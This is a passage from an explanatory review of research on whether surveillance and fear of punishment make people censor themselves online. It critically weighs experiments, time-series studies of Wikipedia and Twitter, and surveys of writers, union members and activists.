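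In focus groups afterwards, some of the 33 participants said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues take this as a sign that the experiment underestimates the real effect. They may well be right, but people's accounts of their own caution are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

### Fear of a public backlash

Some experiments test the fear of social pressure rather than the fear of surveillance. In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) asked 3,152 Americans whether trans women should compete in women's sport and whether people are too sensitive about race (some answered only the first question). They then asked each person for permission to post their answer under their real name on a public Twitter page. Agreeing to this is a more serious commitment than saying one might comment on an imaginary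 post.

Before deciding whether to let their answers be published, some participants read a warning about "cancel culture", with examples of people who had lost their jobs over something they had posted. Others read about a university. Participants who didn't get the warning gave permission to publish 23.5% of their answers. The warning lowered this share by an estimated 2.2 percentage points (standard error 1.6), with a confidence interval from a 5.3-point drop to a 0.9-point rise.

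This weak result is consistent with the one from Kazakhstan, because the interval includes both no effect and a drop of 3.3 points, the size of the effect that Karpa found. The two experiments also warned people about different dangers. For American participants, the danger came from strangers and employers rather than the state, and most had probably already heard a lot about cancel culture.

News about other people's willingness to speak had a clearer effect. Some participants learned that 60% or 67% of an earlier group had agreed to publish, and others that only 13% or 7% had. The figures were real but came from different American states. The higher figures raised willingness to publish by 5.4 points, with a standard error of 2.0. Participants didn't know which views those people had published, so they were responding to how many had spoken, not what they had said. The effect was about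 9 points among people who hadn't read the backlash warning. Among those who had, it was about 3.5 points and not statistically significant.

Participants who knew that the researchers might publish their answers also gave slightly more left-wing ones, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shift was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for participants' age, politics and other characteristics. Morales and Samahita interpret it as conformity, because people with left-wing views were the most willing to publish and participants saw those views as more acceptable in public.

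### When the watcher is software

Unlike a police officer, a classifier can process everything people post, but it can't take offence or gossip about it. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment in which they told people an AI would classify their political views and then measured what they said. The closest experiments study surveillance at work.

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments comparing people's reactions to monitoring by humans and by algorithms. In the first, 107 people recalled times when someone or something had monitored them. In the next two, 157 and 117 people came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them. In the last, 814 people imagined working in a call centre.

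In three of the four experiments, people under algorithmic surveillance felt they had less autonomy. They did worse at generating ideas, and in the recall and call-centre experiments they expressed a stronger intention to resist. In the call-centre experiment, describing the algorithm as a way to help workers develop, rather than to evaluate them, reduced both the loss of autonomy and the resistance.

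In the first three experiments, participants criticised algorithmic surveillance more than human surveillance, so these results don't show that people would censor themselves more under an algorithm. But complaining to a researcher is much safer than complaining to an employer, let alone a government. Resistance could also mean deleting an account, writing in code or refusing to cooperate, and these have very different consequences for public debate.

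Raveendhran and Fast (2021) expect the opposite, that tracking feels less unpleasant when people believe no human is involved. Both ideas could be right in different circumstances. Someone with an embarrassing habit may prefer a machine that can't judge them, while a worker whose pay depends on a score may prefer a supervisor who will listen to an explanation. People's reactions to a dissent classifier would depend largely on whether they expected an official to read the flagged posts.

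Findings about employers may not apply to governments. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* (2026) presents questionnaires for measuring how people change their behaviour under surveillance. Reactions to corporate and government surveillance only partly overlapped, so the final versions use separate questions for each.

Researchers could test the effect of surveillance directly on a real discussion forum. They would randomly tell some users that nobody was monitoring their posts, others that a person would read a sample, and others that software would label every post by its stance on a named law. They could compare how much each group wrote, how critical the posts were and how often users relied on irony or allusion. To separate the effect of software from the effect of closer monitoring, they would also need to vary the share of posts that the person and the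 software each checked.

### What short experiments can measure

The experiments on surveillance and speech all measured the effect of reminding people about surveillance, not the effect of surveillance itself. Participants in the control groups also lived in countries where governments and companies collect data, and many of them knew it. Suppose that 10% of people would decline to answer a question in a country without surveillance, 30% would decline in a country with surveillance, and 33% would decline there after a reminder. An experiment in the second country would find an effect of 3 percentage points and miss the 20-point effect of living under surveillance. A small effect can therefore mean that people aren't very afraid or that they were already being careful.

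Reminding people of surveillance can also exaggerate its effect. Stoycheff's participants saw the same warning three times in one survey, just before questions about politics, which isn't how people encounter surveillance on Facebook. Some may have guessed what the researcher expected and answered accordingly. Festic and colleagues reduced this risk by concealing the purpose of their study, and most people in the focus groups hadn't noticed any difference between the two kinds of article. The effects of a reminder may also fade within minutes. Of the surveillance experiments described here, only the Swiss study followed people for weeks.

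These experiments mostly measured intentions or feelings. People who say they would be less likely to comment might never have commented, and people who say they would speak up may lose their nerve. Shiozaki (2024) notes that measuring chilling effects "remains contentious" in *Web archiving and chilling effects*, a survey experiment about collecting people's posts for archives. Studies of what people actually did online avoid this problem but lack random assignment (see the next section).

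The most realistic experiments would be unethical. Researchers can't have the police visit a random half of their participants, and even a false warning could frighten people or put them in danger. Morales and Samahita didn't want to expose anyone to a real backlash, so they told participants truthfully that they would ask the recruitment company for names, knowing that it had turned down such requests before. The compromise worked, in that only 13% of participants thought it extremely unlikely that their answers would appear online. But it limited the threat to a little-known Twitter page that participants' friends and employers would probably never see.

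Published experiments may also overstate the effect of surveillance if journals or researchers prefer positive results, which is called publication bias. The problem is worst for small studies. Suppose a reminder really lowers willingness to speak by 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and many researchers run experiments the size of Stoycheff's. Only about one in eight would get a statistically significant result. Those that did would report an average drop of about 1 point, more than three times the true effect, because smaller estimates wouldn't reach significance. If journals published only these studies, readers would greatly overestimate how much surveillance silences people.

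Nobody appears to have measured how serious this bias is in research on surveillance and speech. Some null results do get published. Festic and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder in which teaching 500 Austrian students about online data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) also describes the effects found so far as generally small.

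Karpa, Festic and colleagues, and Morales and Samahita all describe their studies as preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. This makes it harder to hide a failed prediction or to search the results for a pattern and then claim to have expected it. Preregistration still leaves researchers some freedom. Karpa departed from the registered plan in some respects, which the paper's supplement discusses. Morales and Samahita had not planned to pool their 2021 and 2023 data, although their main findings are similar when they analyse the two years separately.

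## Studies of behaviour before and after surveillance became known

When a leak exposes a surveillance programme or a harsh new law takes effect, researchers can compare what people did online before and after. Because these studies lack random assignment, another event at about the same time may explain the change.

### Measuring a break in a trend

The usual method is the interrupted time series. Researchers measure an activity at regular intervals, fit a line to the trend before an event, and check whether later activity departs from it:

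activity in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × months since the event

Here a is the starting level and b is the monthly growth before the event. "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so c is the immediate jump or drop, and d is the change in monthly growth.

Suppose people write 1,000 critical posts about the Assembly Act in January, and the number grows by 20 a month. In July, newspapers reveal that the police are reading such posts. People write only 900 that month, and growth of 20 a month then resumes. The averages for the two halves of the year are 1,050 and 950, a drop of 100. But if the earlier trend had continued, people would have written 1,120 posts in July, so the immediate drop is 220, or about 20%.

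Suppose political posts fell by 20% in July, after people learned that the police were monitoring social media. If posts about football also fell by 10%, about half of the drop in political posts probably has nothing to do with the police. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group that the event didn't affect, which is hard to find when a surveillance programme covers almost everybody.

### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures

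In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that showed how much internet traffic the agency collected. In the journal article *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided reading about terrorism on Wikipedia.

Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched the "terrorism" keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism", on a list DHS used to monitor social media. The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the disclosures than before. The immediate drop relative to the trend was about 995,000 views, a third of the total for May 2013.

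The article on Hamas distorted these results. It had about 72,000 views in a typical month, but 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. Without it, the immediate drop was 24%, and growth of 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of 26,000 a month. Penney takes this reversal as evidence of a long-term and possibly permanent chilling effect. Removing the article was reasonable because the wars explain the spikes, but the reversal appears only after its removal and covers little more than a year.

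Penney then compared the 30 articles that raters had found most sensitive with articles on less worrying subjects. (The figures for security agencies leave out two articles with unusual spikes.)

| Wikipedia articles | Immediate drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | Growth turned into decline |
| 23 on security agencies and related subjects | 19%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
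| 34 on infrastructure | 2%, not statistically significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | No significant change |

A set of 26 very popular articles, on subjects such as Google and *Breaking Bad*, showed no significant drop either.

The 26% drop for the terrorism articles was significant and the 19% drop for the security agency articles was not, but the two drops may not differ significantly from each other. When Penney allowed for each month's views tending to resemble the previous month's, the drops became 25% and 7%, a much more convincing gap. Subtracting the general fall in Wikipedia traffic leaves a drop of about 11 percentage points for the terrorism articles.

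Other factors could explain some of the June drop. Bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people in April 2013, which may have drawn readers to articles about terrorism that spring. If so, part of the drop was a return to normal. Students also read less for their courses in summer, and the data include only one earlier June for comparison.

The raters themselves weren't very worried. Penney asked these 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each of the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). A minority of readers could still have stayed away, but with an average this low, a drop in views of a quarter or more is harder to attribute to fear alone. The view counts don't show which countries readers were in, or whether they found the same information elsewhere.

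### Google searches in eleven countries

Penney adapted the design of an earlier study, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014), which used Google's public data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. Some of the terms came from the same DHS list.

After June 2013, Americans searched slightly less for terms that might interest the government. Marthews and Tucker found a fall in privacy-sensitive searches, which Penney puts at 5%. According to Priceonomics, searches for personally sensitive terms such as "escorts" fell in other countries but not among Americans. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, calls it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, but accepts that there was a small, definite change.

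Comparing countries helps rule out some explanations, such as a worldwide loss of interest in terrorism. But the other countries are an imperfect comparison group, because people there heard the same news and the NSA had broader powers to spy on foreigners than on Americans.

Google's data also measure a search's share of all searches, not how many people made it. If people search for a term 1,000 times a day while all searches grow from 1 million to 1.05 million, the term's share falls by about 5% although nobody has become more cautious. Marthews and Tucker compared the sensitive terms with popular ones, which reduces this problem as long as both would have followed the same trend if the surveillance had not become known.

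It is also unclear how long such effects last. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Bing and use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. People changed their behaviour immediately after the disclosures, but the changes "faded quickly", as Penney acknowledges. Preibusch's data ended in January 2014, so they can't show whether the Wikipedia decline lasted.

The Wikipedia and Google studies measured what people read and searched for, not what they said. Somebody who avoids an article about al-Qaeda hasn't withheld an opinion, and may not have one. Readers might also react more strongly than writers to news of secret surveillance, because they thought nobody was watching, while people who post publicly already expect strangers to read their posts. But a post shows what its writer thinks, so writers may have more to fear.

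### Hong Kong after the national security law

On 30 June 2020, China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong with vague bans on secession, subversion and collusion with foreign powers. Police arrested at least 100 people under it within six months, at least 24 of them on speech-related charges. In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Wang and Mayer (2022) studied how Hong Kong's Twitter users behaved afterwards.

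The researchers first took archived tweets from 2019 and checked, after the law had passed, whether the tweets and the accounts that posted them were still public. They did the same for users in three other cities and for a random sample of users who listed a location.

| | Hong Kong | Taipei | Tokyo | New York | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts made private | 8.9% | 11.1% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 6.6% |
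| Accounts deleted | 14.9% | 11.9% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Tweets deleted from accounts still public | 34.1% | 33.9% | 27.9% | 28.6% | 15.0% |

Hong Kong users had deleted more than twice as large a share of their tweets as users in the random sample. (Wang and Mayer write that Hong Kong users were over 247% more likely to delete tweets, but their figures give 127%.) Hong Kong users were also a third more likely to have made their accounts private, but hardly more likely to have deleted their accounts. Wang and Mayer conclude that people stayed on Twitter and hid or removed what they had written.

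The results from the other cities weaken this conclusion. New Yorkers had deleted nearly twice as large a share of their tweets as the random sample, and no security law explains that. The gap between Hong Kong and New York or Tokyo is only about six percentage points, and Hong Kong and Taipei are almost identical. Wang and Mayer suggest that people in Taiwan also feared the law, which applies to offences committed abroad. That is plausible for those who travel to China, but a simpler possibility is that the law had little effect on deletions in either city. The checks also don't establish when people deleted their tweets, and some may have done so during the mass protests of 2019, before the law existed.

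The figures also do not show that people mainly removed political material. Of Hong Kong users' tweets containing politically sensitive words, 36% were no longer accessible because the author had deleted the tweet, closed the account or made it private. At face value, that is lower than the 56% for all their tweets.

The second part of the study gives better evidence of a change in what people said. Wang and Mayer collected about 7 million tweets that 1,500 Hong Kong users posted between January 2019 and mid-2022. They searched these for politically sensitive words, many of which Chinese chat apps censor, and did the same for 1,500 users from the random sample.

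In Hong Kong, the share of tweets with sensitive words peaked during the protests in August 2019, fell as they subsided, and rose again in the summer of 2020. It dropped quickly after July 2020 and kept declining. The share of tweets about music, games, food and other harmless subjects stayed roughly the same, so people hadn't simply lost interest in Twitter. Sensitive subjects never returned to earlier levels in Hong Kong, though in the random sample they sometimes did, for example when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

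People may have had less to say once the protests ended, and the arrests removed some of the most active critics. But tweets about COVID-19 also kept declining in Hong Kong, even during its huge outbreak in March 2022, while the random sample's tweets followed the pandemic more closely. A fading protest movement doesn't explain that decline, but a wider reluctance to discuss public affairs would fit it. Wang and Mayer weren't sure, though, that the authorities would consider the pandemic sensitive.

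The word counts include tweets praising the Chinese Communist Party as well as tweets attacking it, so the study can't show whether critics fell silent more often than loyalists. A stance classifier could have separated the two groups.

After a failed coup in 2016, the Turkish government arrested thousands of people, many of them after investigating their social media. As Wang and Mayer report, Tanash and colleagues found that Turkish users then deleted many old tweets and wrote significantly fewer new ones on some politically sensitive subjects.

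### Saudi critics and their followers

The best evidence that arrests can fail to silence other people comes from Saudi Arabia. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) identified 49 well-known Saudis whom the government had imprisoned between 2010 and January 2017 in connection with their online activity. They included clerics, women's rights activists and campaigners for the Shia minority. Thirty-six still had active Twitter accounts, and 25 of those 36 had left prison, so Pan and Siegel could compare what these 25 tweeted before arrest and after release.

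The former prisoners tweeted less in the first month and over the first year after release. To check that this wasn't ordinary variation, Pan and Siegel compared the change with the changes around 10,000 random dates. Arabic speakers also rated the tweets from −1 (critical) to +1 (supportive). Tweets about the regime averaged −0.7 in the month before arrest and +0.15 in the month after release. A year later the average was negative again, though less so than before arrest. Calls for protest, already rare, almost disappeared.

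Their followers reacted differently. Pan and Siegel looked at people who had retweeted, mentioned or replied to the prisoners, and found no drop in how often they did so after the arrests. They then examined all the recent tweets of about 30,000 of these followers, who on average became more critical of the regime, its policies and Saudi society.

Pan and Siegel call this a backlash, but the increase in criticism wasn't consistently statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that the arrests didn't make these followers less critical. Even that conclusion is limited, because all 30,000 had interacted with a prisoner at least once both before and after the arrest. This excluded anyone whom the arrest frightened into avoiding the prisoner altogether. The analysis of how often people interacted with the prisoners avoids this problem because it included people who had stopped. Its result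 also held when Pan and Siegel left out those who began only after the arrest.

Fourteen prominent Saudis with similar views who had stayed out of prison also kept tweeting as much and as critically as before. Some may have felt safer than their imprisoned peers, for example because they could leave the country.

### Why Hong Kong went quiet and Saudi followers did not

The jailed Saudi critics learned in prison what the government would do to them and could do again, while their followers learned only that it jailed famous critics, which they already knew. There were also far too many followers to arrest, so each one's risk barely changed. Pan and Siegel expect arrests to deter others more where the police punish ordinary users as a warning, because people then learn something about their own danger.

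The Hong Kong law did increase the danger for ordinary people. It created new crimes with unclear limits in a place where huge numbers of people had recently criticised the government. The arrests that followed showed that the authorities would enforce it.

Wang and Mayer measured speech before and after a major change in the law, while Pan and Siegel measured it before and after particular arrests in Saudi Arabia, which was already very repressive. Saudis may have been censoring themselves throughout. A comparison of speech before and after one arrest would miss that, just as a short experiment misses the effect of living under constant surveillance.

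The Saudi result also comes from a time when the government struggled to monitor Twitter because it had so many users, as the information minister admitted in 2013. A classifier would make monitoring easier. The government has since become less selective in its repression, with larger waves of arrests, so the followers' earlier confidence may not have lasted.

### The United States since 2025

Noncitizens' own accounts of falling silent since the State Department began its "Catch and Revoke" visa programme are easier to find than counts of what they posted. OPB's *Trump is using immigration policy to suppress speech, lawsuit claims* (2026) describes a professor who allegedly stopped writing opinion articles for fear of losing a work visa. *Speaking Carefully* (2026) examines how international graduate students experience pressure on their speech. Neither source measures behaviour before and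 after the programme began.

A study of research papers gives firmer figures, though about a different threat. In February 2025, federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), began checking grant applications and other research documents for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) tested whether economists then avoided these words in working papers, which the government doesn't control.

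They collected 14,412 papers from 2020 to 2025 and compared authors at American universities that depended heavily on NSF money with authors at those that depended on it less:

effect = change at dependent universities − change at other universities

Because "equity" can mean company shares as well as fairness, Rohner and colleagues used an LLM to pick out abstracts that used the listed words in connection with gender, race or the environment. The share of such abstracts followed similar trends in the two groups of universities until the end of 2024. It then fell by 7.5 percentage points at the dependent universities relative to the others, a large drop given that only 13.8% of all the papers used the words this way. When they compared each author's papers with the same author's earlier ones, the drop was 4.6 percentage points and no longer quite significant at the 5% level.

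The drop was about the same for papers that didn't acknowledge NSF funding. Rohner and colleagues argue that only self-censorship can explain this. Self-censorship probably does explain much of the drop, which appeared within months, because new research projects usually take longer. But the NSF had cancelled or suspended nearly 2,000 grants by January 2026, so some researchers may have lost the staff or money to finish papers on these subjects.

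This study examines fear of losing funding, not visas. It also concerns a published list, which a cautious author can work around by changing the words while keeping the argument. A classifier that judged the argument itself would be harder to evade.

A similar comparison could measure the effect of the visa revocations by following foreign and American scholars in the same departments, starting before March 2025. The researchers would need to know which scholars were foreign and what each person had posted about Gaza or the government. They would have to protect that dataset, because immigration officials could use it as a list of suspects.

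Academics were also leaving X, formerly Twitter, for other reasons. PoliSciData's *After Musk Took Over, Academics Tweeted Less* summarises a study that found academics were less active after Elon Musk bought the platform in 2022. Researchers who count only how often foreign scholars post there could therefore mistake dislike of the platform for fear of deportation. Elephant in the Lab's *The global decline of research communications in the disinformation field* offers a partial solution. Its researchers counted posts about disinformation by institutions that also study other subjects, so they could compare any decline with the institutions' other research. However, their data run from June 2024 to June 2025, and interest in disinformation would probably have faded after the November 2024 election anyway.

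### Deleted posts and private conversations

Researchers who collect old posts miss the ones people have deleted. Suppose a group writes 1,000 critical posts before a new law and 500 after it, then deletes 340 of the earlier ones. Someone who collects the posts later will find 660 and 500, and report a drop of 24% instead of 50%. For their study of changes of subject, Wang and Mayer collected tweets in August 2022 from accounts that were still public, so their data omit deleted tweets and may understate how much political discussion declined. Archives made at the time of posting solve this problem, but they preserve posts that people later wanted to hide.

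People who stop posting in public may continue in private. When someone makes a Twitter account private, researchers can still see that it exists. If the same person moves to an encrypted chat group, the public record looks the same as if they had stopped talking about politics. Their friends still hear their criticism, but strangers who might have agreed with it no longer learn that someone shares their view. A study of public posts can measure that loss to public debate, but not how many people have stopped talking about politics altogether.

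### Separating surveillance from punishment

The Snowden disclosures revealed surveillance without creating new punishments for reading or speaking, but the best-known studies of their effects didn't measure speech. The Saudi study measured speech, but before and after arrests. In Hong Kong and Turkey, people had reason to fear punishment and closer monitoring at the same time, so the studies there can't separate the effects of the two.

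There may be no single way to separate the effects of surveillance and punishment, because each strengthens the other. Suppose a critic has a 10% chance of being caught and faces a penalty of 1, so the expected punishment is 0.1. A new law raises the penalty to 5, and a new classifier raises the chance of being caught to 20%. The expected punishment is now 1.0, an increase of 0.9. The classifier alone would have added 0.1 and the law alone 0.4. The remaining 0.4 exists only because the government introduced both, so it cannot be attributed to either one alone.

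Researchers could isolate the effect of surveillance more easily if people learned about it while the penalties stayed the same. The 2022 newspaper report on Social Sentinel, the college monitoring software, came close to creating these conditions. Researchers could compare public posts by students at the colleges named in the report with posts by students elsewhere, before and after publication. They would also have to check how many students had read the news.

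## Surveys and interviews about speaking under surveillance

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to ask people why they stopped posting and what they now say only in private. The answers are useful only if people know their own reasons and are willing to give them.

### Writers after the Snowden disclosures

In October 2013, four months after the Snowden disclosures began, PEN American Center, which defends writers' freedom of expression, emailed a survey to 6,570 of its members. PEN's *Chilling Effects* (2013) reports that, of the 528 who replied, 28% had cut back on social media or avoided it because they thought the government was monitoring their communications. For the same reason, 24% had avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails, and 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic.

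The pollsters also counted people who had "seriously considered" these steps, which raised the figures to 40%, 33% and 27%. The lower figures are a better measure of self-censorship, because someone who considers dropping a subject and then writes about it anyway hasn't censored themselves.

Some self-censorship would not show up in a count of posts. One writer dropped an idea for a book about civil defence in the Cold War because of worry about how searches for "nuclear blast" and "bomb shelters" would look. Another avoided discussing politics on a Skype call with a Palestinian writer, for fear of making it harder for him to travel.

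Only 8% of the members replied, and the pollsters warned that this could bias the results in either direction. Members with no interest in surveillance may have deleted the email, while those most afraid of online surveillance may have avoided an online survey about it. One respondent wrote that even taking the survey was somewhat unnerving. About 148 respondents said they had cut back on social media. The true share of members who had done so could range from 2%, if none of the 6,042 who didn't reply had cut back, to 94%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the stated margin of error of 4 percentage points doesn't account for nonresponse. PEN had also opposed the surveillance in court, which may have encouraged members who agreed with PEN to respond.

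Writers' worry about surveillance was a poor predictor of their behaviour. Writers under 50 followed news about surveillance less closely than older writers did, but more of them had cut back on social media or seriously considered doing so (51%, compared with 36%). Younger writers may have used social media more, and so had more to cut back.

A follow-up survey reached 772 writers in 50 countries, and PEN (2015) concluded that self-censorship in liberal democracies was approaching the levels in non-democratic countries. But the respondents had selected themselves, as The Intercept (2015) pointed out, and the most frightened writers in repressive countries had the strongest reason not to respond. Without them, the survey would understate self-censorship in those countries and make the gap with democracies look smaller than it is.

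### Talking about Snowden in person and online

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,801 adults from the general public by telephone in August and September 2013 for *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (Hampton, Rainie and colleagues, 2014). It asked how willing they would be to join in if the government's surveillance programmes came up in conversation. The best-known result is that 86% were willing to discuss the subject in person, but among people who used Facebook or Twitter, only 42% would have posted about it there.

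That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 86% includes anyone who was willing in at least one of four settings. The shares for each setting were 74% at a family dinner, 74% at a restaurant with friends, 66% at a community meeting and 65% at work, still well above the 42% on Facebook and 41% on Twitter. Social media also gave almost no outlet to people who kept quiet in person, since only 0.3% of Americans, or about five people in the sample, were willing to discuss the subject online but not in person.

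People were more willing to speak if they thought their audience agreed with them. Hampton and colleagues report that people who thought their co-workers agreed were 2.92 times more likely to join a conversation at work. This figure compares odds, so the difference in probability is smaller than it suggests. If half of the people who didn't think their co-workers agreed would speak, about 74% of those who did would.

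Although the survey was about surveillance, it is weak evidence about the effect of surveillance because the pollsters didn't ask people why they would keep quiet. Hampton and colleagues thought it unlikely that the average American had become much more guarded by the time of the survey, since the early leaks mostly concerned records of who had contacted whom. They suggested that people might fear disappointing friends, getting into pointless arguments or having an employer find an old post. Response rates were also low, at 8% for landlines and 10% for mobile phones, though the pollsters weighted the answers to match the population.

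Later research supports the link between perceived agreement and speech but suggests that it is usually small. In a 2018 meta-analysis of the spiral of silence, Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found an average correlation of about 0.10 between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If half of all people feel supported and half of all people speak, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of those who don't. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people oppose the Assembly Act and feel outnumbered, while the other 600 favor it and feel supported. At those rates, 180 opponents and 330 supporters would speak, so opponents would make up 35% of the voices instead of 40%.

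Social pressure can also change what people say. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390 survey responses and 20 interviews about the gap between people's private opinions and their posts. People who had large audiences and perceived little support were less likely to express an opinion, and those who did often adjusted it towards what they thought their group believed. The study concerns pressure from fellow users, so it does not estimate how many people hold back for fear of the state.

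### Surveillance, legal threats and laws compared

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, compared several reasons people might hold back online. In March 2014, 1,212 American internet users, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, read short hypothetical scenarios and predicted how they would react. In one, the government was monitoring online activity. In another, they personally received a legal notice about something they had posted. A third described a vague new law that made it a crime to intend to harass or intimidate someone online.

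| Scenario | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | More careful about what they say | Less likely to share things they made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal notice | 75% | 81% | 72% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% | 60% |
| Vague law on online harassment | 39% | 69% | 34% |
| A friend posts about getting a legal notice | not reported | 76% | not reported |
| Surveillance by an internet company | not reported | 61% | not reported |

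The personal notice had the strongest effect on speech, which fits both the theory that people fear punishment and Penney's later argument that a threat against a particular person adds to the chilling effect. Only 34% said they would challenge a notice they thought was mistaken, and 81% of the rest gave the expense as a reason not to.

The scenario doesn't establish that surveillance generally silences people more than laws do, because the law in it was aimed at harassment, and people who don't harass anyone had little reason to fear it. A vague ban on criticising the government might have produced a very different ranking.

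These percentages need to be read with caution. Someone who would avoid only one topic counts as less likely to speak about "certain topics", and being more careful could mean checking facts or being polite. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and 62% is far above the effect of about three percentage points that Karpa found when people in Kazakhstan were reminded of surveillance before answering real questions. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 62% as the share of people whom surveillance would silence.

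Penney concludes that women are more likely to be chilled than men. The detailed results support this for the personal legal notice, but women and men gave almost the same answers about government surveillance.

### What union members deleted and stopped posting

More recent figures come from people with a specific reason to fear the government. In October 2025, three labour unions sued to challenge the monitoring of noncitizens' posts (EFF, 2025). They are the Communications Workers of America (CWA), the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the United Automobile Workers (UAW), which also represents about 120,000 people in higher education. Each union surveyed its members, and the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) reports the results.

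| | UAW | CWA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who already knew of the monitoring | 770 | 126 | 1,008 |
| Changed their social media activity because of it | 471 (61%) | 41 (33%) | 332 (33%) |
| Noncitizens who did so | 217 of 257 (84%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |
| Held back from posting at least once | 384 | 33 | 274 |
| Removed posts | 178 | 14 | 111 |
| Made a public account private | 124 | 10 | 79 |
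| Deleted an account | 122 | 16 | 89 |

These data come from unions that are suing over the monitoring and need to convince a court that it harms them and their members. The unions chose the questions, and they called the programme "Viewpoint-Driven Monitoring of Non-Citizens' Social Media", although the parties dispute whether the government selects people by viewpoint. Members who wanted to help the lawsuit had a reason to reply and perhaps to overstate what they had done.

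The percentages also leave out everyone who hadn't heard of the monitoring, because the survey ended for them after the first question. Among all 1,655 AFT respondents, 20% changed their behaviour, not 33%. For the CWA, the share was 18%. The AFT has more than 1.8 million members, so the respondents were less than 0.1% of the union.

Fear could bias the results in the other direction. According to the unions, some members avoided union meetings, stopped following union accounts and even stopped completing surveys about contract negotiations, because they thought any link to the union might attract attention. People that frightened would probably have ignored a survey about surveillance too. So the figures are good evidence that hundreds of people say they have withdrawn from public debate, but they don't show what share of noncitizens have.

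In anonymous accounts, individuals described what they had changed. One graduate student on a visa removed everything about Palestinians or gender identity before travelling abroad in March 2025, and estimated that they had cut their online activity by 75%. A permanent resident deleted an X account because it had too many old posts to check, and stopped teaching a topic on Palestine in case a recording appeared online. Another academic now uses only Instagram stories, which disappear after 24 hours. These people were trying to protect themselves from searches of their old posts as well as from ongoing monitoring.

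A few UAW respondents, 27 in all, did the opposite and made a private account public. Of these, 22 said they feared government action if they didn't. All but one had also taken steps to limit access to what they expressed. A researcher who only counted public accounts would see these people becoming more open and miss those steps.

Fear of monitoring can't be separated from fear of deportation in these answers. Several members said they had acted after the government detained student protesters, including Mahmoud Khalil, and one cited the detention of Rumeysa Öztürk over an opinion article. Officials had also issued public threats, such as a warning that "EVERYONE should be on notice".

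### Citizens who keep quiet for others

The unions allege that many US citizens have stopped speaking online to avoid drawing attention to noncitizen relatives, friends and colleagues. Their surveys give this some support. In the UAW survey, 453 respondents changed their social media activity because they feared that the government would target them or someone they knew. At most 217 of them had said they were noncitizens, so at least 236 had not. The same calculation for the AFT gives at least 227. Most of the people in these two groups were presumably citizens. Since citizens don't depend on a visa, they were probably worried about somebody else.

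Of those 453 UAW respondents, 275 feared for international students in their lives, as did 122 of the 270 AFT respondents who gave the same kind of reason. A professor may be willing to risk posting criticism under their own name but unwilling to expose a student who appears in the same photographs. The civil rights coalition that opposed ICE's vetting plan in 2017 had warned of such an effect.

Some UAW and AFT members, especially citizens, said the monitoring had made them more active in their union. The surveys asked about changes in general, so the totals may also include a few people who responded by posting more.

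Unions have also become more guarded. One UAW branch has begun removing or archiving posts that show people's faces, and New York University's graduate worker unit has softened some of its language on political subjects. The UAW says some supporters did not vote in a recent union election because they feared surveillance. That loss of political participation would not show up in anyone's posts.

### Trust and organising in Uganda and Zimbabwe

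For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2023), Murray, Fussey and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe who had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it. The interviewees included opposition party members, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists, so most already had reason to expect trouble from the state.

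The interviewees overwhelmingly reported self-censorship and also described damage to their relationships. Some avoided individuals and organisations they believed the government was watching, and some found that others avoided them. These accounts from both sides make the finding more convincing than if interviewees had described only their own caution.

Surveillance also reduced trust within groups, which made organising harder. If members of a campaign against the Assembly Act suspect an informer among them, they may stop sharing plans with everyone. They may also distrust newcomers and so recruit fewer people. The group could lose the ability to arrange a demonstration while its public posts continue as normal.

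Human informers were a large part of the problem in Zimbabwe. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'*, a related 2023 study by Stevens, Fussey and colleagues, describes a mixture of social media monitoring and traditional surveillance by people, whose labour is cheap. Informers can join encrypted chat groups and pass on the messages, so encryption offers no protection against them. All five researchers had also worked on the study of both countries, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

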